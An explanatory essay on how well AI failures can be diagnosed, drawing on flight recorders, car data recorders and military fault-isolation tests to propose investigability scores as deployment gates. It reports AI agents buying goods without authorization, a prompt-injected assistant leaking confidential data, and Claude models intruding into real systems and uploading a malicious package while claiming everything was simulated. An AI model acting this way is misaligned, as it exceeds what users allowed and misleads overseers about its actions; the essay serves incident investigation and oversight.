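# Investigability: scoring how well an AI system's failures can be diagnosed, and using the score to gate deployment

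## What investigating an AI failure requires

Investigability is how well investigators can find out what happened and why after an AI system fails. Older fields of engineering design for it. Airliners carry flight recorders, and makers of electronic equipment measure how precisely a technician can trace a fault to a component. The word has no standard definition in AI governance, but AI systems need investigability too, because companies let them issue refunds, submit trades and delete files. When such an action goes wrong, somebody has to find the cause before anyone can repair the system or decide whether to keep using it.

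Take an invented case. An office manager asks an AI assistant to find the best projector under $1,200 and send her a shortlist. Forty minutes later the assistant sends a receipt instead. It has ordered a projector for $1,180 on the company card, although she authorized no purchase and the assistant normally asks before it pays for anything. An investigator who takes up the case has five questions to answer:

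1. What did the system do between the request and the payment?
2. Which version of the system did it?
3. What had the system seen by then, in the way of instructions, web pages and messages from shops?
4. Why did it buy the projector when the task was to report back?
5. Would it do the same again, and how often?

In February 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, OpenAI's Operator, which carries out tasks on websites, spent $31.43 on a grocery delivery when its user had asked only for a price comparison. A safeguard should have made it ask for confirmation first. OpenAI admitted the mistake but did not yet know why it had happened. In a statement that the NZ Herald printed, the company said it was "actively examining why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

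Such an assistant is built around a model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and whose behavior depends on numerical weights learned in training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in time. A scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and passes on its output. A tool call is a request by the model to use a tool, for example to fetch a web page or submit an order. The model, scaffold and tools together make an agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting on the world without a person directing each step. Many agents also write out a chain of thought, text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. The trace of a run is the timestamped record of all this. Identifying which version ran means identifying the checkpoint, the scaffold and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head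 of every conversation), because a developer can change any one of them without changing the others.

A deployment gate is a condition that a system must meet before anyone may release or use it. A regulator or buyer could use such a gate to require a minimum level of investigability. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is one in which it could have caused harm but did not, though usage varies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition of an incident covers only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm.

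### Causes and the records that test them

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most developed framework for explaining why an agent failed. It borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other industries, where analysts treat an accident as the end of a chain that runs from an organization's practices down to one person's slip. The chain for agents has three kinds of link.

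System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffold. Even the developer can find these hard to identify. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, the company could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. Contextual factors are specific to the task. They include the wording of the request, the state of the tools and the information the agent encounters, which may contain a prompt injection (text that an attacker plants in a page or an email to redirect the agent). Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of the harm: the agent overlooks an input, misjudges what it means for the task, chooses a bad course of action or carries out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term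 for observable flaws in behavior, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors, so "the model misread the request" is seldom a complete diagnosis. The categories of cause also overlap, and an investigator should classify each cause under whichever category suggests a fix. For example, a successful prompt injection might require a better input filter, or blocking the site that carried it.

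The framework yields hypotheses, and testing them takes evidence of three sorts. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each component of the scaffold. System documentation and access cover the exact version, its settings, the log of changes and, for severe incidents, a chance to run or inspect the same model. Tool information covers what each tool could do, who gave the agent access to it and what state it was in before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Applied to the projector, the scheme looks like this:

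| Hypothesis | Kind of cause | Record that tests it | What happens without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a shop's page instructed the agent to order | Contextual | The page as the model received it | The shop may have changed the page, so nobody can confirm or exclude an injection |
| An edit removed the rule about confirming purchases | System | The system prompt in force that day and its change log | Today's prompt contains the rule, which proves nothing about the day of the order |
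| The model asked for confirmation and the scaffold lost the question | System | Logs of the scaffold's own inputs and outputs | A bug in ordinary code passes for a fault of the model |
| A new checkpoint made the model readier to act unasked | System | Exact version, and access to the old and new checkpoints | Nobody can compare the two |
| The shop's "reserve" button placed a binding order | Contextual | Tool documentation, and the cart before and after | An accidental order looks the same as a deliberate one |
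| The model took "find the best projector" as an instruction to buy | Cognitive | The request, the chain of thought and the actions | The investigator sees the purchase and has to guess at the reading behind it |

The lost confirmation question may be the most instructive row, because an investigator without scaffold logs might recommend retraining the model and leave the bug unfixed. Ezell and colleagues drew up a longer table of this sort, with eighteen kinds of record. Only five bear on cognitive errors: the chain of thought, the model's responses and actions, metadata such as timestamps, system settings, and access to the model. The last two are mainly useful for re-running the incident. The five don't include the user's prompt, which is odd, because an investigator needs the request to show that a model misread it. A diagnosis of the final error depends heavily on the chain of thought,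 and Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced an action.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues could establish from the public advisories that the scaffold had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not establish whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require the activity logs and the chain of thought, which are not public.

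The records often no longer exist. According to the same paper, in 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored. An office manager who discovers the projector on a quarterly statement may be too late to retrieve the records. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) similarly says that the operators of most deployed systems never collected the data needed to answer questions such as whether a failure would have occurred without the model, and that this evidence is permanently lost by the time someone asks.

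### Noticing a failure and explaining it

One glance at a receipt was enough to detect the projector purchase, but even perfect detection doesn't identify a failure's cause. Software engineers measure detection and diagnosis separately. arc42, a reference for software architects, distinguishes the mean time to detect a fault from the mean time to identify its cause after an alert. It defines diagnosability, the nearest established term to investigability, as how well a system's own signals let people trace a failure from its symptoms to its cause. Detection can also be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

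An AI failure can go undiscovered for months, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found in 2026. On July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a break-out by its own models, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations during exercises that should have had no internet connection. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything. On July 30, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reported the incidents together with a diagnosis. According to the report, a misconfiguration had left internet access open, the models had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation, and the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure"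 than to an alignment failure.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of its July account, which had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The company now regarded that reliance as a mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly stating that everything around it was simulated. Investigators showed each tool output from the run, without the preceding context, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems, whereas the model's reasoning in the original run had clearly treated about 1% as real. The investigators also restarted the run just before the model committed to the upload and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that its target might be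 real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. Only an unambiguous notice that the host was live stopped the upload by the original route.

If a change in a model's stated belief barely changes its conduct, a mistaken belief is a poor explanation of that conduct. Anthropic now points to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no single root cause in the model's training. The company acknowledges weaknesses in its experiments, including simulated tool responses and heavy reliance on other language models as graders. The traces of these three incidents were available in July, but the investigators needed more time and better methods. Their first search also missed a set of transcripts, so a fourth incident, from January, surfaced only in August.

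Transparency and explainability overlap with investigability but are not the same as it. According to *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute NIST is now revising, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. An investigator wants to answer all these questions about one past event, using whatever evidence survived. A developer may publish a long account of how it trained a model but keep no log of what the model did when it failed. Investigability also differs from safety, because a dangerous agent may be easy to investigate if its records are excellent, while an agent that rarely fails may leave no useful evidence when it does.

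### Four components and the investigator's access

Whether a diagnosis can succeed depends largely on four properties of a system and its records. Log completeness is the share of the events relevant to a failure that the retained records contain. A log with millions of entries may still lack the one web page that carried an injection. When an agent makes a purchase, its provider, the shop and the bank each hold part of the record. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would attach a short-lived task reference to every step of a job and bind it to the user's signed authorization, so that participating companies could link their records. Even a complete trace does not locate the cause, however. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads an injected message and issues a refund. The call to the refund tool only executes a decision that the agent made one step earlier.

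Trace fidelity is how closely a record matches what the system did and, for reasoning text, what drove the behavior. Investigators could reconstruct the model's actions from the Mythos 5 transcript, but its chain of thought led to a mistaken first diagnosis.

Reproducibility means that a past failure can happen again under recorded conditions, exactly or at a similar rate. Rerunning the agent seldom achieves this. *Chronicle* (2026) gives three reasons: a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness; the information that tools read has changed since the first run; and retries alter how many times a step runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools afresh, from a controlled replay, in which the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or fixed rules for the tools' responses.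 A recording has no response for a request the agent did not make the first time, so the experimenter also needs a rule for such requests. Shah reports how often a replayed agent repeats its original action and claims nothing more exact for models that run on a provider's shared servers, so the answer to "would it do so again" for the projector will probably be a rate.

Interpretability tools explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, so they do not depend on the model's account of itself. Anthropic used one that turns internal activity into paragraphs of plain English, and the results weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state. Such tools can also produce false explanations. Although the chain of thought had caused problems in the July report, Anthropic's investigators still trust it and the answers to follow-up questions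 more than these tools, because researchers have the most practice reading them.

Access is a fifth condition, because all of this helps only an investigator who can reach it. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorized transaction. The model's provider has white-box access (weights and training data) and traces the steering to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant has grey-box access (logs, prompts and tool records, but no model internals) and reaches medium confidence. A regulator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, cannot tell a fault in the model from a fault in what the model was reading, and learns that the provider has since updated the model. Dehghantanha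 and Homayoun have not tested their workflow on real investigations, so the three confidence levels are argued rather than measured.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's point that investigators often lack the evidence they need is harder to dispute. The exact text in the model's context when it failed is usually lost once the request ends, unless logging was already on. Weights and training data last and often reveal the most about a fault's origin, but the provider keeps them, and the party harmed first can't access them. For outsiders, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want model version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between a behavior and the version and settings that produced it. Outsiders can also get access by contract. Anthropic, for example, has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

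Investigability in the stricter sense is the probability that a given kind of investigator, with given evidence and a given budget, correctly identifies the cause of a system's failure. The same agent can have a high value for its developer and a low one for a regulator, or a low value after three days' work and a higher one after two months. Correctness is hard to confirm because an investigator may arrive at a plausible explanation and never learn whether it is true. Measuring how often diagnoses are right therefore requires failures whose causes are already known. Evaluators usually plant a fault in the system, called a seeded failure, and check whether investigators find it.

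## Flight recorders as a condition of take-off

Aviation regulators set rules for the evidence available to accident investigators, but they do not measure how often investigators identify the right cause. In the US federal regulations, the eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* has the plainest rule, which forbids airlines to operate a turbine-powered airliner without an approved flight data recorder. An airliner flies equally well without a recorder, so the rule can ground an airworthy aircraft because a later failure might be impossible to investigate. This makes it the clearest precedent for a deployment gate based on investigability.

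The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets common standards for flight recorders in Annex 6 to its founding convention. National and regional authorities, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), turn these standards into binding law.

### What the two recorders capture

The US rule on flight data recorders lists 91 measurements. Aircraft built after October 1991 must record 34 of them, those built after August 2000 must record 57, and those built after August 2002 must record 88. The list includes altitude, airspeed, engine thrust and whether the autopilot was engaged. It also separates the pilots' control inputs from the positions of the control surfaces, so an investigator can tell a wrong command from a wrong response. The recorder must run from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the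 landing roll and retain the last 25 hours. Airlines must also establish how recorded values correspond to the real ones across each instrument's full range, so the rule requires trace fidelity as well as log completeness.

The cockpit voice recorder captures radio traffic, the crew's conversation and other flight deck sounds. Investigators can work out engine speed from the noise and hear stall warnings or the landing gear moving. They also learn from the conversation what the pilots believed was happening and what they meant to do, which no sensor measures.

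Airliners need crash-protected recorders, which EASA's *Appendix 3 to Opinion No 02/2019* (2019) defines as able to withstand very severe crash conditions. The specific requirements are in ED-112A, a specification by the European standards body EUROCAE that US approvals also use. The protected memory must survive a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, a steel pin driven by a 227-kilogram weight dropped from three meters, an hour of fire at 1,100 °C, ten hours at 260 °C and the water pressure at a depth of 6,000 meters.

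A recorder that survives a crash doesn't help investigators if it has already recorded over the relevant part. In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and passed over two aircraft there before climbing away. By the time the airline's managers understood how serious this was, the voice recorder, which kept only the last two hours of audio, had overwritten the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of what the crew perceived or how they made decisions. The board listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018 and has counted at least 14 more since.

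ICAO and the EU responded sooner than the United States. Both require cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of sound on commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms built since the start of 2021. The US rule, the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), covers airliners built from May 16, 2025, and extends to smaller new aircraft in 2027 and 2029. Congress separately gave airlines until May 2030 to refit their existing airliners.

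The longer recorder costs much less to fit in a new aircraft than in an existing one, which matters to anyone designing such a rule. The FAA estimated that it adds at most $5,209 to the cost of each new aircraft. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs about $25,000 for the unit alone, or about $582 million across the 23,273 aircraft in the US fleet that carry one.

Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns. Pilots' unions feared that employers or prosecutors would use the longer recordings against pilots, and some commenters expected crews to censor themselves, which could cause accidents. US regulations bar the FAA from using a recording to fine a pilot or take away a license, but the agency has no power over what an airline does with a recording after getting the device back. The FAA judged that the investigative benefit outweighed these concerns.

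### Departing with a broken recorder

Recorders fail, and regulators do not ground every affected aircraft at once. A minimum equipment list sets out which items may be out of order at departure, and for how long. Each airline writes its own list, which can be stricter than the manufacturer's master list but not looser. The guidance that EASA publishes for European master lists contains these limits:

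| What is not working | How long the aircraft may keep flying |
|---|---|
| A separate cockpit voice recorder | At most 8 more flights, and less than 72 hours, with the flight data recorder working |
| One function of a combined voice and data recorder | At most 8 more flights, and less than 72 hours, with the other function working |
| One of two required combined recorders | 10 calendar days |
| Up to 5% of the required flight data parameters | 90 calendar days or until the next maintenance inspection, whichever comes first |

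US practice allows an aircraft to fly for three flight days with either recorder broken, again provided the other one works. The authorities thus accept losing one recorder for a short period, but not both.

If more than 5% of the required parameters are missing, the whole flight data recorder counts as broken. This threshold is the closest thing in the recorder rules to a minimum score, but it is crude because it counts every parameter equally. An aircraft that must record 88 parameters could fly for three months with four missing, even if those four were the only ones that could explain a particular failure. Even basic checks that recorders worked took some pressure to establish. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1990), the NTSB was still asking the FAA for better maintenance and operating standards, three years after an earlier set of recommendations on recorders.

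An airline has to show that the recorder is on board, that it works, and that it covers the listed parameters for the required time, but nobody has to show that an investigator could find the cause of a failure from the recording. In the 1990s, several Boeing 737s had accidents or incidents in which the rudder seemed to move without a command from the pilots, including seven incidents between 1996 and 1999 in which the crew kept control. All of these aircraft carried the recorder that the rules then required. But the rules did not require them to record the positions of the control surfaces or the aircraft's movement about its three axes, and the FAA acknowledged that neither it nor the NTSB could definitively establish the causes.

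Regulators responded by adding to the list of what flight recorders must capture. US rules now require 737s built after August 2000 to record the pilots' control forces, the commands and status of the yaw damper (a device that moves the rudder automatically) and the status of the standby rudder valve, with a deadline of February 2011. The weakness of a gate built on a fixed list is that regulators add the missing parameter after a failure has exposed the gap. Aviation can tolerate this delay because aircraft types stay in service for decades and their designs change slowly. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so a list based on the last model's failures could be out of date before it takes effect.

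### The missing four minutes of Jeju Air 2216

On December 29, 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan in South Korea with its landing gear up, overran the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Both flight recorders survived, but Korean officials noticed that data was missing and sent them to the NTSB. The NTSB found that both had stopped recording about four minutes before the impact, according to ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash*.

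According to FlightGlobal, Korean investigators reported that the two recorders had "simultaneously stopped", which suggests a loss of power rather than two separate faults. A Reuters report based on unnamed investigators, carried in Gulf News' *South Korea's deadly Jeju Air crash*, is consistent with a loss of power. According to that report, birds had struck both engines, and the pilots shut down the less damaged left one, which stopped the generator that powered the recorders. The Korea Times (2025) noted reports that the aircraft had no recorder independent power supply, a backup battery that keeps a voice recorder running when the aircraft's power fails.

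If those reports are right, the emergency disabled the recorders meant to document it. The relief rules are based on the assumption that one recorder can stand in for the other, which fails when both depend on the same source of power. The recordings apparently end at the engine shutdown, so they cannot show what the crew saw, said and tried in the minutes before the aircraft touched down without its wheels.

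Investigators turned to other evidence and examined the engines and wreckage, which answered some questions. Financial News' *Jeju Air crash jet was traveling at 232 km/h* (2026) reports that an analysis that a lawmaker released in January 2026 put the jet's speed at the embankment at 232 km/h. The crew's reasoning is harder to recover from physical evidence. Bereaved families and the pilots' union protested that the investigation board was blaming the pilots too early.

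The investigation had problems besides the missing recordings. In July 2025 the board published an update that described the damage to the right engine but not the left, which it had in its possession. A former NTSB investigator called the update "cryptic" in Arab News' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed*. Under ICAO's rules, investigators should publish a final report within a year or, failing that, a public statement on each anniversary. As the first anniversary approached, the board had no plan to publish either, according to the Oman Observer's *A year on, Jeju Air crash report delayed*.

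South Korea moved to change its rules before the crash had been explained. In March 2025 its transport ministry told parliament that it would require the backup power supply on aircraft that Korean airlines newly bring into service, as Asia Business Daily's *Mandatory Implementation of Auxiliary Power Units for Black Boxes* reported. US rules have required about ten minutes of independent power for the voice recorder on airliners built since April 2010, and the Jeju aircraft dated from 2009. The European Commission (2019) added a similar requirement to EU law to match ICAO's standard. Ten minutes of power would have covered the gap in the sound recording. However, the Korean plan concerns voice recorders, so an aircraft with separate voice and data recorders could probably still lose its flight data in the same way.

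### Recorders in automated road vehicles

Cars carry a much smaller device, the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking, accelerator position, seat belt use and airbag timing. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. US rules do not require a recorder, but they specify what it must store if a car has one. In December 2024 the US road safety agency NHTSA increased the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at two samples per second to 20 seconds at ten samples per second. The recorder saves data only when a sudden change in speed or an airbag deployment triggers it, so it keeps no record of most near misses.

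When a car can drive itself, investigators must also establish whether the car or the person was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Here too, a car cannot be approved without a recorder, in this case a data storage system for automated driving. It stores a time-stamped entry whenever the driving system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency maneuver, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry must be traceable to the software version running at that moment. With AI agents, it is often unclear which version acted. The United States has concentrated on reporting. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to notify it of certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but this does not guarantee that the vehicle recorded what an investigator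 needs.

A log of this kind can show that the system was in control and had not asked for help. That may settle who is liable, but it won't explain why the system failed to brake for something in front of it. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

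Under Regulation No. 157, the stored entries for such a crash would correctly show that automation was on, that the driver received no request and that a collision occurred, but they would not show the cause. To find it, investigators needed the sequence of classifications and predicted paths, which they had because Uber's test vehicle logged its perception in detail. Neither the UN regulation nor the US rule on event data recorders requires carmakers to keep a history of how the software classified an object. For robots, the IEEE 7001 standard grades how much of this kind of information a system must give to accident investigators. The corresponding record for an AI agent is the full trace, though even that may not suffice when a fault appears only intermittently, as with the bugs in Anthropic's model-serving systems in 2025.

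## Fault isolation rates in electronic equipment

Buyers of military electronics have long tested whether a diagnosis finds the right cause, which the recorder rules leave untested. An engineer puts a known fault into working equipment, a technician or an automatic test looks for it, and observers count the successes. A contract can set a minimum success rate, and equipment that falls below it fails acceptance.

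A flight-line mechanic usually repairs a radar by replacing the faulty unit with a spare, so the diagnosis has to identify the unit but doesn't have to explain why a chip inside it failed. If the diagnosis identifies the wrong unit, the mechanic sends a good one back to the depot, waits for a spare, and then finds that the radar still doesn't work.

### Detection, isolation and ambiguity

The main measures come from MIL-STD-2165, the US Department of Defense's *Testability Program for Electronic Systems and Equipments* (1985). Much of it concerns built-in test, the circuits and software that equipment uses to check itself.

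The fault detection rate is the share of all faults that the tests detect. The fault isolation rate is the share of detected faults that the tests trace to no more than a stated number of units. A specification usually sets one percentage for isolating a fault to a single unit and a higher one for isolating it to a few units. The false alarm rate measures how often a test reports a fault where none exists.

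An ambiguity group is the set of parts that a diagnosis cannot tell apart. DSI, a maker of diagnostic software, explains in its *Glossary* (2017) that the tests can isolate a fault to this set but not to any subset of it. Suppose an amplifier sends a signal through a cable to a display, and the only test checks whether a picture appears. If the screen is blank, any of the three parts could be at fault. If engineers add a test point where the cable meets the display, a signal there points to the display, and no signal points to the amplifier or the cable. Each fault produces a pattern of test results, called its signature, and a technician cannot separate two faults with the same signature by those tests alone.

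Both rates weight each fault by its failure rate, λ, so a fault that occurs ten times a year counts ten times as much as one that occurs once:

- Detection rate = (sum of λ over detected faults) ÷ (sum of λ over all faults)
- Isolation rate for groups of up to L units = (sum of λ over detected faults whose ambiguity group has at most L units) ÷ (sum of λ over all detected faults)

Where engineers have no reliable failure rates, they may count every fault equally.

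### How a demonstration works

The 1985 standard relies for its demonstrations on an older one, MIL-STD-471A, whose amended version, *Maintainability Verification/Demonstration/Evaluation* (1975), describes how to choose the faults. Its example is a radar with five main units, including an antenna and a receiver/transmitter. A demonstration runs roughly like this:

1. Engineers divide each unit into replaceable modules and list the repairs that each module may need.
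2. They estimate how often each module fails, allowing for how many there are and how much of the time they operate. They then group similar repairs and work out each group's share of all expected failures.
3. They assemble a pool at least four times as large as the test. For 50 demonstrations they need 200 candidate repairs, of which 35 come from a group with 17.7% of expected failures and three from a group with 1.6%.
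4. They draw the 50 at random in the same proportions, which gives those two groups nine repairs and one. The buyer may watch the draw or take part in it, down to the choice of the specific faults.
5. An engineer inserts a fault, for instance by fitting a failed part or opening a connection. A technician who does not know the answer runs the tests.
6. Observers record whether the tests noticed the fault, which units they named and how long this took. The engineer restores the equipment and inserts the next fault.

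The 1975 procedure mainly measured repair times, but the Department of Defense later had contractors use the same sessions to check fault detection and isolation. Because a small sample can give the wrong result, the older standard's formulas for sample size account for both the producer's risk (the chance that good equipment fails the test) and the consumer's risk (the chance that bad equipment passes).

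Suppose engineers insert 200 faults. The tests detect 190 of them and correctly narrow 152 to one replaceable unit. The detection rate is 190/200, or 95%, and the isolation rate is 152/190, or 80%. If the tests narrow another 19 faults to two or three units, the isolation rate for groups of up to three is 171/190, or 90%. The tests isolate 76% of all 200 faults to one unit, but the 80% rate is the closer analogue of investigability, because an investigation starts only after somebody notices a failure.

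These totals may hide large differences between kinds of fault. In the table below, the same equipment goes through the same tests twice, and only the mix of inserted faults changes.

| Kind of fault | Mix A: inserted | Detected | Narrowed to one unit | Mix B: inserted | Detected | Narrowed to one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | 120 | 118 | 112 | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Power supplies | 50 | 48 | 32 | 50 | 48 | 32 |
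| Connectors and wiring | 30 | 24 | 8 | 90 | 72 | 24 |
| Total | 200 | 190 | 152 | 200 | 179 | 112 |

With mix B, detection falls from 95% to 90% and isolation from 80% to 63%. A manufacturer who inserted only circuit board faults could report 98% detection and 95% isolation. The proportions of inserted faults therefore have to follow failure rates, and a buyer would want to be present when the faults are drawn.

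Because the isolation rate is weighted by failure rate, adding an unreliable component can raise it. Suppose equipment has 100 detected failures per million hours, of which the tests isolate 80. If a designer adds a component that fails 100 times per million hours but is always easy to identify, the isolation rate rises from 80% to 180/200, or 90%, even though the equipment now fails twice as often and its original faults are no easier to isolate. *Thinking Beyond* (2016), a paper that DSI distributes, disputes a related assumption, that smaller ambiguity groups always make equipment easier to maintain. Extra tests also take time and money, and at some point they take more than they save.

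### What inserted faults cannot measure

Inserting physical faults is slow and expensive, and the packaging of circuits prevents engineers from inserting many of them. The Department of Defense therefore encouraged engineers to inject faults into a software model of the circuit, where they can try a very large number. They must first confirm that the fault-free model behaves like working hardware. Even a fairly large physical demonstration yields limited data on how well the tests will perform in service, but it can reveal a wrong assumption in the model, and the engineers then have to redo their predictions.

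Inserted faults also reveal little about false alarms, which occur when nothing is wrong. Measuring those requires running healthy equipment for a long time under realistic conditions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*, Representative Michael Turner told a congressional hearing that the F-35 fighter's maintenance software had an 80% false-positive rate. If that means four in five reported faults were not real, mechanics had good reason to doubt any single report. Making the tests less sensitive reduces false alarms, but the tests then miss more real faults.

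Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. Technicians record "cannot duplicate" when they fail to confirm a fault that the built-in test reported, and "retest okay" when a unit that malfunctioned in use passes its tests at a better-equipped workshop. The fault may be intermittent, or the original test may have been wrong. The 1985 standard includes a checklist question about whether the built-in test saves data from failures that nobody can repeat in the workshop, and one could ask the maker of an AI agent the same question.

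That checklist is part of a separate score for designs that have not been built yet. Engineers rate each feature from 0 to 100, give it a weight from 1 to 10 and take the weighted average. The Department of Defense suggested that a threshold of 80 to 90 would make contractors take the exercise seriously, but added that the exact number was not very important because the parties could still negotiate the weights. For example, a design that scores 50 for access to test points and 100 for clear labels averages 55 with weights of 10 and 1, but 95 with the weights reversed. A demonstration shows whether a technician succeeds, while the checklist only records features that should help the technician, as the recorder rules do for crash investigators.

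### Disputes over the denominator

MIL-STD-2165 defined even the detection rate in two ways, one counting all faults and the other only detectable faults, as Sheppard and Kaufman pointed out in 2001 in *Formal Specification of Testability Metrics in IEEE P1522*. In the worked example, suppose that six of the ten missed faults are in unused circuits where no test could find them. Without those six, detection is 190/194, or 98%. Excluding a fault is reasonable if it can never affect anything. The Department of Defense did not allow the exclusion for faults that a test could find in principle but that the hardware made impractical to test for. It wanted the hardware redesigned in those cases.

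Sheppard and Kaufman complained that software tools used different calculations for measures with the same name, so buyers could not compare the results. They led the group drafting IEEE 1522, a standard under which tools would compute every measure from one shared description of a system's faults, tests and possible diagnoses. It distinguished between predictions based on the design and historical measures based on maintenance records, which could be used to check the predictions.

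IEEE (2005) published the finished standard in March 2005 and withdrew it in January 2010. After a 1994 policy memorandum cancelled military standards, the US military reissued its guidance as a handbook, *MIL-HDBK-2165* (1995), which it reviewed and kept in force in 2014. An international standard, IEC's *Maintainability of equipment* (2007), also covers the verification of testability by tests. Engineers have measured fault isolation for decades without settling on one permanent set of definitions, which suggests that AI regulators need not wait for one, although they do need to define the denominator of the fault isolation rate in the rule.

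### When observations can reveal a fault at all

An isolation rate describes how tests performed on a sample of faults. In 1995 Meera Sampath and colleagues defined a stricter property that an engineer can check on a model of the system before anyone builds it. They worked with discrete-event systems, which change state through distinct events, such as a pump starting or a valve closing. Sensors record only some of these events. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath et al., 1998), a failure is an event that no sensor records, and diagnosis means inferring from the recorded events that the failure has happened.

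A fault f is diagnosable if there is some number n such that, once at least n events have followed f, every history consistent with the observations contains f. Formally, let s be any history that ends with f, t any continuation of s with at least n events, and P(st) the part of the combined history that the sensors record. Then every history w that the system could produce with P(w) = P(st) must contain f. The same n must work for all histories, so it is not enough for each fault to be detected eventually. The definition assumes that the system keeps running and never goes on indefinitely without a recorded event.

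A water pump with a valve shows how a system can fail this test. The pump has two healthy states, idle and running. The event "start" takes it from idle to running, and "stop" takes it back. While the pump is idle, the valve may stick shut, which no sensor records. This puts the pump in a third state, idle with a stuck valve. From there, "start" takes it to a fourth state, running with a stuck valve, and "stop" takes it back to the third.

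A healthy pump and a pump with a stuck valve both produce the record start, stop, start, stop, for as long as they run. The observer cannot tell the two apart after any number of events n, so the fault is not diagnosable.

Adding a flow sensor that reports "flow" or "no flow" after every start makes the fault diagnosable with n = 2. The healthy record becomes start, flow, stop, and the faulty one becomes start, no flow, stop. Only a stuck valve can produce "no flow", so once the valve has stuck, the next start and the sensor report that follows it are enough to identify the fault.

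A perfect log of starts and stops, kept for years, would never have revealed the stuck valve. The log must contain an event that differs between the two histories. Diagnosability also depends on what the observer can see. If the owner withholds the flow readings, an investigator can't diagnose the stuck valve, just as with the first pump.

### From circuit boards to AI agents

These methods carry over best to the scaffold of an AI agent, because a developer can list its components and break them on purpose. In the case of the unwanted projector, a tester could delete the rule about confirming purchases, hide an instruction on a shop's page or make the scaffold drop the model's question to the user, then see whether an investigator can tell these faults apart. Without the scaffold's logs, an investigator can't tell whether the model never asked or the scaffold lost the question, so the two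 faults form an ambiguity group. A record of the messages between the model and the scaffold would distinguish them, as the flow sensor does. The test should also include runs with no planted fault, to measure how often investigators blame a component that worked.

The model itself fits the scheme badly. It has no list of replaceable parts with known ways of failing, only billions of weights that jointly produce its behavior. The Department of Defense advised designers to prefer chips whose manufacturers had disclosed their internal structure and failure modes in enough detail for effective testing. The developer of a large language model has every weight but no such catalog to disclose. Isolating a fault to "the model" doesn't help much either, because a second copy has the same flaw. In electronics, isolating a fault to one unit would be a complete success, because a spare normally works.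 A useful diagnosis of a model failure has to identify something that people can change, such as a batch of training data, a particular update or a missing filter.

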